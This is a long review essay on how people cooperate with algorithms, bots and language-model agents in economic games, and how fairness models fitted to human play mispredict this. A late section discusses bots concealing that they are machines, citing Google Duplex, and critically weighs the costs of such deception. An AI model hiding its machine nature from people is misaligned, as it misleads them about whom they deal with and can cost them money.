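In a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report the opposite of Bigman and colleagues' result. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants considered an algorithm more motivated by sexism than a person who had taken the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so differences between research teams can't fully explain the reversal, and the poster's abstract doesn't explain it. Small changes in how researchers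 describe an algorithm may be enough to change whether people see it as neutral or prejudiced.

### Stricter, more lenient or based on something else

People rated a language model's stingy splits as less appropriate than a person's, yet they were usually less angry at an algorithm that discriminated than at a person who did. One possible reason is that people judge an action in norm elicitation, while their outrage and punishment depend on who acted. Someone could think a model has no right to keep £8 and still see no point in being angry at it.

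That cannot be the full answer, because people in several of Bigman and colleagues' studies also rated the algorithm's action itself as less wrong. The type of wrongdoing may matter more. Discrimination suggests hostility toward a group, and few people think a program dislikes women. But keeping most of the money requires only self-interest, and a person who lets a model bargain for him can still be selfish. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that people sometimes use machines to avoid blame for an unfavorable offer, which could make a low offer from a model look worse.

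No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by asking people to judge a model that keeps most of the money, in one case because its user told it to and in the other because of an error the user didn't know about. If people are objecting to the user's selfishness, they should judge the error much less harshly. If they judge machines mainly by outcomes, they should judge the two cases about the same.

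So far, the evidence better fits the idea that people judge machines on a different basis from humans than the idea that they are always stricter or always more lenient with machines. They seem to give less weight to the machine's motives and more to the outcome and the people behind the machine.

### Do people act on the standards they state?

Participants in the large ChatGPT project by Dvorak and colleagues both played for money and answered questions about what was appropriate, so their behavior can be compared directly with their stated standards. On average, they thought it was acceptable for someone to let ChatGPT make their decision, rating it 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral.

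Yet players treated people worse for choosing to let ChatGPT decide for them. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions in the five games into an index of how much those decisions contributed to the players' earnings. The index was 0.71 when the other person decided for themselves and 0.63 when that person had chosen to let ChatGPT decide. When chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, the drop was smaller, from 0.69 to 0.65.

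This could mean that people say delegation is fine but punish it anyway, although choosing to delegate does not seem to have provoked much extra ill will. Dvorak and colleagues separately measured generosity toward the other person, and it was not significantly lower when that person had chosen ChatGPT than when chance had made that choice.

Some of the lost earnings had little to do with fairness. In one game, both players did best by making the same choice. The share of participants who made the most common choice fell from 69 percent with a human to 60 percent with ChatGPT. Neither player could gain at the other's expense, so participants were probably less sure what ChatGPT would do.

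The lower offers to ChatGPT in the ultimatum game (4.53 on average, compared with 4.81 to a person) are harder to explain this way. Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask how much people should offer a model, so participants may have believed a lower offer was appropriate or may have cared less about being fair.

People treated low offers from a model much like low offers from a person, both in what they did and in what they considered appropriate. The smallest offer participants would accept averaged 4.12 from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but only about 1 percent. In Niszczota and Antoniou's norm study, participants saw no difference in how appropriate it was to reject a low offer. In both studies, the model acted for a person.

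Dvorak and colleagues' participants did not become less fair when they knew only that ChatGPT might have made the other person's decision. In some groups, the other person could use ChatGPT without revealing it, and people did so for 41 percent of their decisions. Participants expected this. If they had treated each partner according to the chance that ChatGPT was involved, the index should have fallen by about 0.02 or 0.03. Instead, it was 0.71, slightly higher than with partners known to be human.

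Judgments about discrimination match paid behavior less closely. Xu and colleagues' participants wanted to punish algorithms less than people, while Eng and Yam's participants paid to retaliate against both equally often. Participants in the discrimination studies read about someone else's treatment, whereas a player who receives an unfair share is the victim. Victims may care less about whether the offender could have acted differently. A seven-point scale can also pick up a difference in feeling too mild to change a decision about whether to punish.

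The difference can also disappear when people are asked about practical consequences. According to Xu and colleagues, Bigman and colleagues asked in an early version of their work whether the discriminatory algorithm should be discontinued and whether the company should apologize, and found no significant difference between algorithms and humans. People may be less angry at a machine but still want someone to fix the problem.

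When people play for money, their treatment of humans and machines differs most in how they repay cooperation, but none of these studies measured the norm for repaying it. For example, we don't know whether the second players who took everything from the AI in the 2019 trust game thought this was acceptable, or thought it was wrong and did it anyway.

Researchers could test whether exploiting machines violates people's own standards of fairness. They could pay people to rate how appropriate it is for the second player to take everything from a human, from a machine whose earnings go to nobody, and from a machine that plays for a person. If people rated it equally inappropriate in all three cases, those who exploit machines would be breaking a norm they recognize. If people rated it acceptable only when nobody receives the machine's earnings, exploiting such a machine would fit their standards,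 but exploiting a machine that plays for a person would not.

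## Disclosure, repeated play and the machine's behaviour

When a game ends after one choice, only a player's own standards or feelings can stop her from taking everything from a cooperative machine. If the game continues, the machine can retaliate, so even a selfish player may have a reason to treat it well.

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes between how a machine responds to a person's actions and whether the person sees that response as a sign of social obligation. People may cooperate at high rates with a machine simply because it retaliates, without seeing any social obligation in its response. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary either the machine's behaviour or people's beliefs about what it is, while keeping the other constant.

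### What repetition adds

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 90 points a round if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 120 points and the other got nothing. After each round, the game had a fixed probability of continuing.

Suppose the partner cooperates until the participant defects, then defects for the rest of the game. With an 85 percent chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts 6.7 rounds on average. Over a game of that length, a participant who always cooperates earns about 600 points, compared with about 347 for one who always defects, who earns 120 in the first round and 40 in each later one.

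Cooperating is still a risk, because the partner may be someone who always defects. A participant who cooperates with such a partner in the first round gets nothing instead of 40 points.

| Chance that the game continues | Gain from cooperating if the partner retaliates | Loss from cooperating first if the partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 points | 40 points |
| 55% | 31 points | 40 points |
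| 85% | 253 points | 40 points |

A selfish player who thinks the two kinds of partner are equally likely should cooperate if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires the chance of another round to be above about 58 percent. Earlier experiments found that cooperation between people rises sharply around this kind of threshold.

Repetition also lets players build a reputation. A partner who has seen several cooperative moves has some reason to expect another, so a player who defects loses more than one round of cooperation.

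A purely selfish person would treat a human and a machine alike if she expected the same moves from both. If people cooperate less with a machine that behaves just like a human, either they wrongly expect the machine to behave differently or something other than their earnings is affecting their choices.

### Telling people that they face a bot

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separately varied who people played with and what they were told about their partner. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

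The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Crandall and colleagues had shown in *Cooperating with machines* (2018) that algorithms could get people to cooperate as much as other people do. According to Anwar and Georgalos, that study also found that letting a program send prewritten messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation.

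Participants in the 2019 experiment cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. The bots drew more cooperation mainly because they kept it steady over the 50 rounds, while cooperation between humans declined.

People cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Bots that people took for humans drew more cooperation than real humans did, but disclosure removed this advantage. When people knew their partner was a bot, cooperation started lower than in human pairs and caught up only after many rounds, as cooperation between humans declined.

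The label had no significant effect in the first round, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a partner labelled a bot, whatever the partner had done before. In the second round, believing that the partner was human increased cooperation about half as much as the partner's having cooperated in the first round. People seem to have given a supposed bot less credit for cooperating and to have been less forgiving when it acted selfishly.

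The 10-point gap partly reflects how partners reacted to the way people treated them, so it measures more than prejudice. S++ has an "aspiration level", a target payoff that starts at what mutual cooperation would earn. The target falls when the other player defects, and a lower target makes the program less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when participants knew they faced a bot. Their initial reluctance to cooperate therefore made the bot less cooperative, which probably discouraged them further. The large gap in the repeated games in Spain is harder to interpret for the same reason.

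People who cooperated more with bots also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58. This may be partly because more successful games encouraged people to keep cooperating, but it suggests that many participants were reducing their own earnings by defecting. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that data suggested they would be better off treating the bot as a human, but this advice made essentially no difference. Either these people didn't believe it, or earning as much as possible wasn't their only goal.

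### Copying humans or maximizing profit

Blonski's team compared three kinds of partner in games played by 1,847 people. Some participants played with other people. Others played with an "imitator", a program that picked someone from the human sessions and copied what that person had done in similar situations. The rest played with an "optimizer", which had learned through trial and error to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which of the three they faced.

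Each participant played ten repeated games. The next table shows how often they cooperated in the opening round, leaving out the first three games.

| Chance that the game continues | With a human | With the imitator | With the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator behaved almost like a human, but people cooperated with it 11 to 23 percentage points less. Since the incentives were about the same, this gap is good evidence that people regard machines differently. But the reason may be that participants saw no one to be generous to, rather than that they disliked machines, because nobody received the program's earnings and the instructions didn't mention them.

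The optimizer's results in the first two rows mostly reflect incentives. More than half of the people cooperated in the opening round of their first game, but the optimizer never opened with cooperation in those games, and people learned to protect themselves.

In the longest games, the optimizer always opened by cooperating, yet people cooperated with it less than with a human. Blonski and colleagues concluded that its cooperative strategy encouraged people to cooperate, but not enough to offset their reluctance to cooperate with an algorithm. Their payoff figures suggest another explanation, that people were exploiting the optimizer's cooperation. Participants averaged 70 points a round against other people but 87 against the optimizer, which averaged only 56. That 31-point gap could arise only if, in at least a quarter of rounds, the participant defected while the optimizer cooperated.

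Defecting against this program was evidently profitable. It had trained against copies of people who were playing with other people, so its training included no players who knew they were facing an algorithm. Training a program to maximize profit against one population can leave it easy for another to exploit.

### Rewards, punishments and groups

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) put nearly 2,000 people into groups of four. They told some groups the truth, that all the players were human, and told everyone in the other groups that the other three players were machines. Because no machines took part, any difference in cooperation between the two conditions had to come from what people believed about the other players.

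The groups played 20 rounds of a public goods game, in which each player decided how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each contributed token therefore returned 1.6 tokens to the group, but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

Players in some groups could then reward or punish individual players, at a cost to themselves. The next table shows how much less people contributed when they thought the others were machines.

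| What participants could do or see | Gap in contributions, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also give punishments | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also give either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions in both kinds of group, but the machine penalty remained. When rewards and punishments were both available, there was no clear machine penalty.

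Part of the improvement in the gap may have come from people cooperating less with humans. Compared with having only one of the tools, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to humans by 1 token. The drop in contributions to humans makes up about a third of the improvement, but it could easily be chance. The evidence that both tools work better than punishments alone is also weak, because a rough calculation from the intervals puts that difference just short of statistical significance.

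It is uncertain how rewards and punishment work together, because Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation only after seeing the result. People who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. They stopped when punishment was possible. Participants used only 2 to 4 percent of their opportunities to punish, so the threat seems to have been enough.

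This is a change in incentives, because the players had to worry about what a machine could do to their own earnings. By contrast, a machine that sounds hurt by a punishment may make the punisher feel better. Participants still rewarded supposed machines less often than humans when both tools were available, at 31 percent of opportunities compared with 46 percent.

The penalty also depended on how many of the participants' partners they believed were machines. When they believed that only one or two were, they contributed as much as people in all-human groups.

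In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found something similar with a real program. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. Players could contribute up to 100 tokens a round and saw only the group's total. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

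Participants' contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round. Any effect of the AI label was smaller than 5 tokens, according to a test that the researchers added after planning the study. The three participants in each group influenced one another, so the results may be less precise than they would be with 236 independent participants. The label also made no clear difference to participants' choices in a later one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma or to how appropriate they thought different contributions were.

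Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label didn't matter because participants couldn't see what the AI had contributed. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because Makovi's participants also saw only a total in the first condition and still contributed less when all their partners were supposedly machines. A simpler explanation is that the group also included two humans, so anyone who held back tokens because of the AI would also take money from them.

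### Agents that are fair but not always kind

The language-model experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair personas removed most of the incentives that repetition creates. Participants played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time, so no partner could punish them later. The two players exchanged four short messages before each choice. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers gave each an instruction about its persona. They told the fair agents to care about both players but put their own interests somewhat first.

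The participants were students in China. The researchers told half of them whether their partners were humans or machines. The next table covers that half.

| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Participants who broke the agreement | Partners who broke the agreement | Cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% | n/a |
| Fair agent | 88% | 57% | 10% | 4 points lower |
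| Cooperative agent | 81% | 68% | 0% | 17 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 79% | 72% | 27 points lower |

The 4-point difference for fair agents was not significant, with a confidence interval from 13 points lower to 5 points higher. People broke their word to these agents more often than to humans, but cooperation was about equal because the fair agents reached more agreements. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of rounds in which participants made and kept an agreement, which was about 38 percent with fair agents and 41 percent with humans.

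Money cannot explain why people treated the fair agents better than the cooperative ones. Defecting earned a participant 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated, and 30 more if the partner defected. Because fair agents sometimes defected, people had slightly more to gain by defecting against them. Participants who thought of all the machines as one program might have worried that it would remember them, but the instructions gave them little reason to.

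The better treatment therefore suggests that people regarded the agents differently. On average, participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than the fair ones, but less intelligent. They also expected other people to cooperate more with the fair agents than with the cooperative ones. They were split on whether others would repay the cooperative agents' kindness or take advantage of it.

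The researchers argue that an agent seems more like a person when it is willing to withdraw cooperation. They point out that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This is a correlation, and the agents' personas differed in much more than how often they broke promises. An experiment would have to vary promise-breaking alone to show that it increases cooperation.

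Students who faced fair agents under the accurate label were in Xi'an, while those who faced humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents were in Kunming. Differences between the two groups of students could also have produced some of the result.

The other half of *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, in which students knew only that a partner might be a human or a machine, helps a little. The students who faced humans and those who faced fair agents were both in Xi'an, and their cooperation differed by only 2 points. But the fair agents' advantage over the cooperative ones was also small, at 4 points, and could easily be chance. The claim that fair agents can match humans is better supported than the claim that fairness works better than unconditional kindness.

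### Gender labels and human-like features

Designers have also tried to change how people regard machines by making them seem more human. They have given robots eyes, emotional expressions, humanoid bodies and hair that suggests a gender. Makovi's team describes this approach as not very effective, and other reviews find mixed results that vary between cultures.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labeled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants also predicted what each partner would do.

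Overall, people cooperated with humans 51 percent of the time and with AI 48 percent of the time, a difference that was not significant. Their reasons for defecting differed more. If we combine the reported percentages, people defected while expecting cooperation in about 15 percent of choices with humans and 21 percent with AI, and defected while expecting defection in 35 percent of choices with humans and 31 percent with AI. People exploited AI more but distrusted it less. These effects nearly canceled out, so cooperation rates were similar despite a difference like the one Karpus and colleagues had found in 2021.

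The gender label mattered much more to overall cooperation. People cooperated with partners labeled female 59 percent of the time and with those labeled male 40 percent of the time. In about half of the defections against partners labeled female, people had expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 18 percent of defections against partners labeled male. People exploited AI partners labeled female most often.

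The reported margins of error imply that each person made several choices, which the tests seem to treat as independent. The smaller differences are therefore less certain than they look, including the finding that men cooperated less with AI than with humans (43 compared with 48 percent) while women treated the two about the same.

Labelling a machine as female might make people cooperate more with it, but it would do so by drawing on their stereotypes about women, and it may also invite exploitation. Bazazi and colleagues warn that gendered machines could reinforce those stereotypes and affect how people treat each other.

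### Conditional and unconditional kindness

A machine that always cooperates gives a selfish person no reason to do the same. In Blonski's game, she earns 120 points a round by defecting against it and 90 by cooperating. We would therefore expect people to cooperate more in repeated games if the machine's cooperation depends on theirs, even if they feel nothing for the machine.

Most of the evidence from repeated games fits this. S++ punished prolonged defection and kept cooperation steady, while the optimizer tolerated a lot of defection and people profited from it. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 played close to tit-for-tat, and people cooperated with it at least as much as with a human when chat was available.

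In the games without chat, the most common strategies were to always defect, or to cooperate until the partner defected and then defect for the rest of the game. Once people could chat, the strategy of always defecting disappeared. Cooperation was less than one percentage point higher when people chatted before every round than when they chatted only at the start, although earlier research had found that continued conversation helps human pairs cooperate. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so the players had few broken agreements to repair.

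It is harder to tell whether chat also made participants feel some obligation to GPT-5.2. When they could chat every round, about 40 percent of those playing with the model seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those playing with a human. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with humans, which 40 percent used, but nobody seemed to use it with the model.

This could mean that people felt more generous toward the model, or that they trusted it to keep cooperating and so never had to show how they would react if it defected. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players make the same choices as long as their partner cooperates. Anwar and Georgalos accept that their data can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

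Telling participants which round is the last would help show why they cooperate with a machine. Someone who cooperated only for the money should defect in that round, because the other player can no longer retaliate. If people kept cooperating with the machine as often as with a human, that would be much better evidence that they felt they owed the machine something than cooperation in earlier rounds.

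### Hiding that a partner is a machine

If people cooperate more with bots they take for humans, a company might be tempted to hide that its bots are machines. Google's Duplex, a voice assistant that booked appointments by phone, imitated human hesitations. Critics called it deceitful for hiding that it was a machine, even though the people it called could still complete the booking.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to deal with a machine that pretends to be human, and that deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot can't ask each person for permission, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. The researchers therefore suggest that people would have to agree in advance on a policy that allows some bots to hide their nature.

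They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where the judges agree not to know who is playing. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A screen helps the orchestra choose good players and also makes the audition fairer to the musicians. A bot has no claim to fair treatment, so hiding its nature brings only the practical benefit.

The deception can also cost people money. Someone may repay a generous partner because she thinks a person will receive the money. If the partner is a program whose earnings go to a company or to nobody, she has given up money because of a false belief. The gain in cooperation would then come from misleading people about who receives their money.

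A public policy of allowing hidden bots could also make people suspicious of real humans. In the GPT-4 experiment, human pairs who thought their partners might be machines agreed to cooperate 67 percent of the time and broke 55 percent of those agreements, compared with 76 and 45 percent for pairs who knew their partners were human. These groups were in different cities, so the difference may have another cause. Dvorak and colleagues, however, found that people did not contribute less when they knew only that ChatGPT might be deciding for the other person. If suspicion does reduce cooperation, hidden bots would harm even people who never met one.

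## Where fairness models fitted to human play go wrong

Economists usually fit fairness models to games between people. A company could use such a model to predict how customers will treat an AI agent, and a computer scientist could build one into a simulation. Both would be assuming that people apply the same preferences to a machine as to a person. The one-shot games that Karpus and colleagues ran in 2019 and 2020 test this assumption well because the partner could not retaliate. The results suggest that a model fitted to human play would overestimate how fairly people treat an AI.

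### Calculating beta from people's choices

The figures below come from applying the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the payoffs and counts from Karpus and colleagues, who did not themselves estimate beta, the weight a person puts on being ahead of the other player. The calculation assumes that participants treated the AI's points as earnings.

A second player in the trust game repays if her beta is above 0.3. In the last decision of the Reciprocity game, a player can split four stars equally or take them all. Splitting is worth 2 and taking them all is worth 4 − 4 × beta, so he splits if his beta is above 0.5.

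The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also 0.3 for a player who is certain her partner will cooperate, so the table includes only the Prisoner's Dilemma players who said they expected cooperation.

| Decision | Beta needed to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | Above 0.3 | 75% (55 of 73) | 34% (26 of 77) |
| Reciprocity game, last decision | Above 0.5 | 43% (21 of 49) | 22% (11 of 51) |
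| Prisoner's Dilemma, expecting cooperation | Above 0.3 if certain | 71% (42 of 59) | 54% (28 of 52) |

The results with human partners are consistent with each other. Two games imply that nearly three-quarters of people have a beta above 0.3, and the Reciprocity game implies that fewer have a beta above 0.5. A model fitted to these results would predict that 75 percent of second players would repay an AI, which is 41 percentage points too high.

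The rough distribution that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 is more accurate with the AI, but only by luck. It predicts that 40 percent of people will cooperate in every row of the table, which is close to the share who repaid the AI in the trust game and far below the share who repaid a human.

### Why a lower beta may not be enough

Assuming that people have a lower beta toward machines does not fully correct the model, because the two decisions with a threshold of 0.3 imply different reductions. The trust game implies that 34 percent of people have a beta above 0.3 toward the AI, while the Prisoner's Dilemma implies that 54 percent do.

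Suppose each person's beta toward an AI is a fixed fraction of their beta toward a human. If that fraction were 0.6, a person would need a beta of at least 0.5 toward humans to reach the 0.3 required to cooperate with the AI. Based on the Reciprocity game, 43 percent of people have a beta that high, so 43 percent should cooperate with the AI in both of the other games. No single fraction fits both results, because it would have to be below 0.6 to produce the 34 percent in the trust game and above 0.6 to produce the 54 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

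This is only suggestive, because the groups are small. A closer comparison leaves out the trust game players who had not expected the AI to cooperate. Of the rest, 35 percent (22 of 63) repaid it, 19 points below the figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, about 1 to 37 points).

Selection could also have produced the difference. People who want to cooperate may be more likely to expect cooperation. Only about half of the Prisoner's Dilemma players expected it from the AI, compared with more than 80 percent of second players in the trust game, so the Prisoner's Dilemma figure may come from an unusually generous group. Among all 101 people who played that game with the AI, 36 percent cooperated, almost the same as in the trust game. However, selection should also have raised the figure for human partners, which was no higher than in the trust game.

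Participants were also not certain what their partner would do. If a player thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, the formula implies that she cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if

beta > (0.3 + alpha × (1 − p)) / p

where alpha is the weight she puts on being behind. For someone who is 80 percent sure and has an alpha of 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Doubt should therefore make people cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the trust game. This fits the results with humans, where 80 percent of the second players who had expected cooperation repaid it and 71 percent cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the AI, the order was reversed, so allowing for doubt makes the AI results harder to explain.

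The results from Chicken support the same conclusion, but only weakly, because even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate in Chicken if they doubt that the AI will. Among people who expected the AI to cooperate, 57 percent cooperated, although the threshold for someone who is certain it will cooperate is higher in this game, at 0.375.

### Four ways to repair the model

A modeler could change the formula in several ways, and they make different predictions.

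| Change to the model | What it predicts | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate alpha and beta for machines | People put the same weight on a machine's earnings in every game | One person's choices toward one machine in several games |
| A term for intentions | People repay a machine more if it could have acted selfishly | The same move by a machine with an alternative and one without |
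| A weight on the beneficiary | People are fairer to a machine if a person receives its money | The same machine with different recipients |
| Separate beliefs about machines | People treat machines differently only when they have to guess the machine's move | Choices made before and after learning the machine's move, with paid predictions |

The easiest change is to give machines their own weights, but one set for all machines would not be enough. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which used the same payoffs, 56 percent of Japanese second players repaid the AI, so the weights would have to differ between countries. The weights would also have to differ between machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a 2026 article on the GPT-4 agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas, reports that only the fair agents drew as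 much cooperation as humans did. When the experimenters labeled the agents, they called all of them "intelligent machines", so a single set of weights for machines cannot explain why people treated them differently. A model with separate weights for every country and agent could describe past experiments but would predict little about new ones.

A fairness model with a term for intentions might explain why people treated the AI better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the trust game. The first player in a trust game may cooperate for selfish reasons, whereas cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma always costs a player money, so it looks kinder. People may credit an AI with kindness only when its move has no selfish explanation.

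But then people should also have cooperated relatively often with the AI in the Reciprocity game, where selfishness could not explain its move either. Instead, they cooperated with it only about half as often as with a human, as in the trust game. An intentions term could still fit this result if people think an AI is never really kind, but then it would not explain why they cooperated with it relatively more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

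Dvorak and colleagues compared cases where a person chose to delegate to ChatGPT with cases where the delegation was random, which tests reactions to the person's intention. Testing reactions to the machine's own intention would require varying whether the machine had a selfish option.

A weight on the beneficiary has the most direct support. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people shared much more with a machine when a person received its earnings, and Ozkes and colleagues found that people were more willing to give up higher payoffs in that case. This weight can also explain why some people repaid the AI in 2019, when the instructions did not mention who would get its money. If the participants who imagined a recipient repaid as often as they would have repaid a human, and the others never repaid, then about 45 percent of all participants must have imagined one, which is plausible.

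The same reasoning implies that about 76 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation imagined a beneficiary. They read the same description of the AI as players of the other games, so it is hard to see why they would have imagined one much more often. The beneficiary may therefore explain much of the gap between humans and machines without explaining why the gap differs between games.

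Separate beliefs about how humans and machines will act cannot explain the largest gap, because the second player in the trust game already knows what the AI did. These beliefs matter more when people have to guess what the other player will do, as did the first players who were less willing to trust ChatGPT.

*How social cognition can inform social decision making*, a 2013 review, suggests that beliefs also affect the ultimatum game. People may reject a person's low offer because they expect that person to offer more next time, while they expect a computer to repeat its offer. This explanation does not fit Sanfey's experiment, in which participants played only one round with each person but ten with the computer. Someone who rejected offers to get better ones later would have had more reason to reject the computer's.

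Each of these changes may be partly right, but a model that included all of them could fit almost any results for the three decisions in the earlier table. An experiment could test only second players in a trust game, who already know the machine's move, so beliefs about that move would not affect the comparison. The experimenter could vary whether the machine had a selfish option and whether a person received its money. If people repaid the machine equally rarely in every version, separate weights would be enough. If repayment rose only when a person received the money, the model would need to include a beneficiary but not the machine's intentions. The same participants could then play a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how much their beliefs add.

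### When cooperation is a mistake

All of these repairs depend on people understanding the game. If someone cooperates by mistake, the formula will wrongly give them a high beta. Economists have used computer partners to find out how often this happens, reasoning that nobody has a social motive for giving money to a computer.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had students play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with 50 tokens each per round. A player earned one cent for each token she kept, while each token she contributed earned every member of the group, including her, half a cent. Even if everyone else contributes everything, the Fehr-Schmidt formula for groups implies that a player will do the same only if her beta is above 0.5.

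Twenty students played with other people, and 32 played with three computers. The researchers told the second group that the computers' contributions were predetermined and announced the total before each choice. A student who contributed therefore lost half a cent per token without helping another player or influencing the computers.

Students contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 percent when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounted for about 54 percent of what students contributed when playing with people. With computers, contributions fell from 46 percent in the first round to 14 percent in the last, as expected if the students were learning. With people, they fell only from 62 to 51 percent.

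This calculation assumes that every token given to the computers was a mistake. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that some students may have wanted to save the experimenter money, avoid looking greedy or help people they suspected were really there. But the computer version may have made the incentives clearer than the human version, in which case 54 percent is too low.

*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) challenged the usual explanation of why people contribute more when others do, which is that they want to do their fair share. Many experiments ask participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Most people give more as that average rises, and researchers call them conditional cooperators. The study found the same behavioral types when people played with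 computers, and people who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more.

That study had only 72 participants. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test with 845 people in Switzerland, each of whom answered once for human groupmates and once for computers that contributed at random. Of these people, 76 percent were conditional cooperators with humans and 69 percent were with computers. Contributions to computers were 89 percent as large as those to humans.

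Only 7 percent of participants behaved as concern for other people's earnings would imply, cooperating conditionally with humans and giving nothing to computers. A model fitted only to the human games could have labeled ten times that many people fair-minded. The questions may explain part of this gap, because asking participants to respond to every possible contribution suggests that their responses should differ.

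Other researchers think better instructions solve most of the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training and did find different behavioral types when people played with humans than when they played with computers. Participants also contributed significantly more with humans. Similarly, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling people which strategies maximize individual and group income had no significant effect on their contributions.

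However, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the participants in one of Wang's experiments still gave the wrong answer to a question from the 2016 study. The question was whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. The researchers suggest that some people think their own choice can influence the others within the same round.

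Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang's participants still cooperated substantially with computers, and that the study had no comparison group with less training. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That advice is sensible for new experiments but doesn't help with fitting models to old ones.

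The kind of confusion Strømland and colleagues describe could explain the odd pattern in the AI results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone might cooperate because they mistakenly believe this makes the AI more likely to cooperate. The second player in the trust game cannot make this mistake, because the AI has already moved. Karpus and colleagues tested whether participants could read the payoffs, but that test would not have detected the mistake. However, the same mistake should also have raised cooperation with humans in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

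The trust game is therefore the safest basis for estimating beta. Its second player chooses between two known outcomes, so the 34 percent who repaid the AI were probably not all confused. If some of them repaid it because they thought a person would get the money, treating all cooperation with machines as confusion would underestimate how much people care about fairness.

### When people know they are training an AI

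A computer program can also learn a fairness model directly from people's choices. This assumes that people choose the same way whether or not a program is learning from them.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this assumption in five experiments. Participants in an ultimatum game decided whether to accept offers from other people or an AI. The researchers told only some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where the research took place, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6.

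People who thought they were training the AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them the training had ended.

Suppose a responder would normally accept $3 out of $10 but rejects it while training an AI. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, rejecting it requires an alpha above 0.75. A program fitted to her training choices would estimate her alpha at above 0.75, although her ordinary choices show that it is lower. The program would then offer her more than she would normally insist on.

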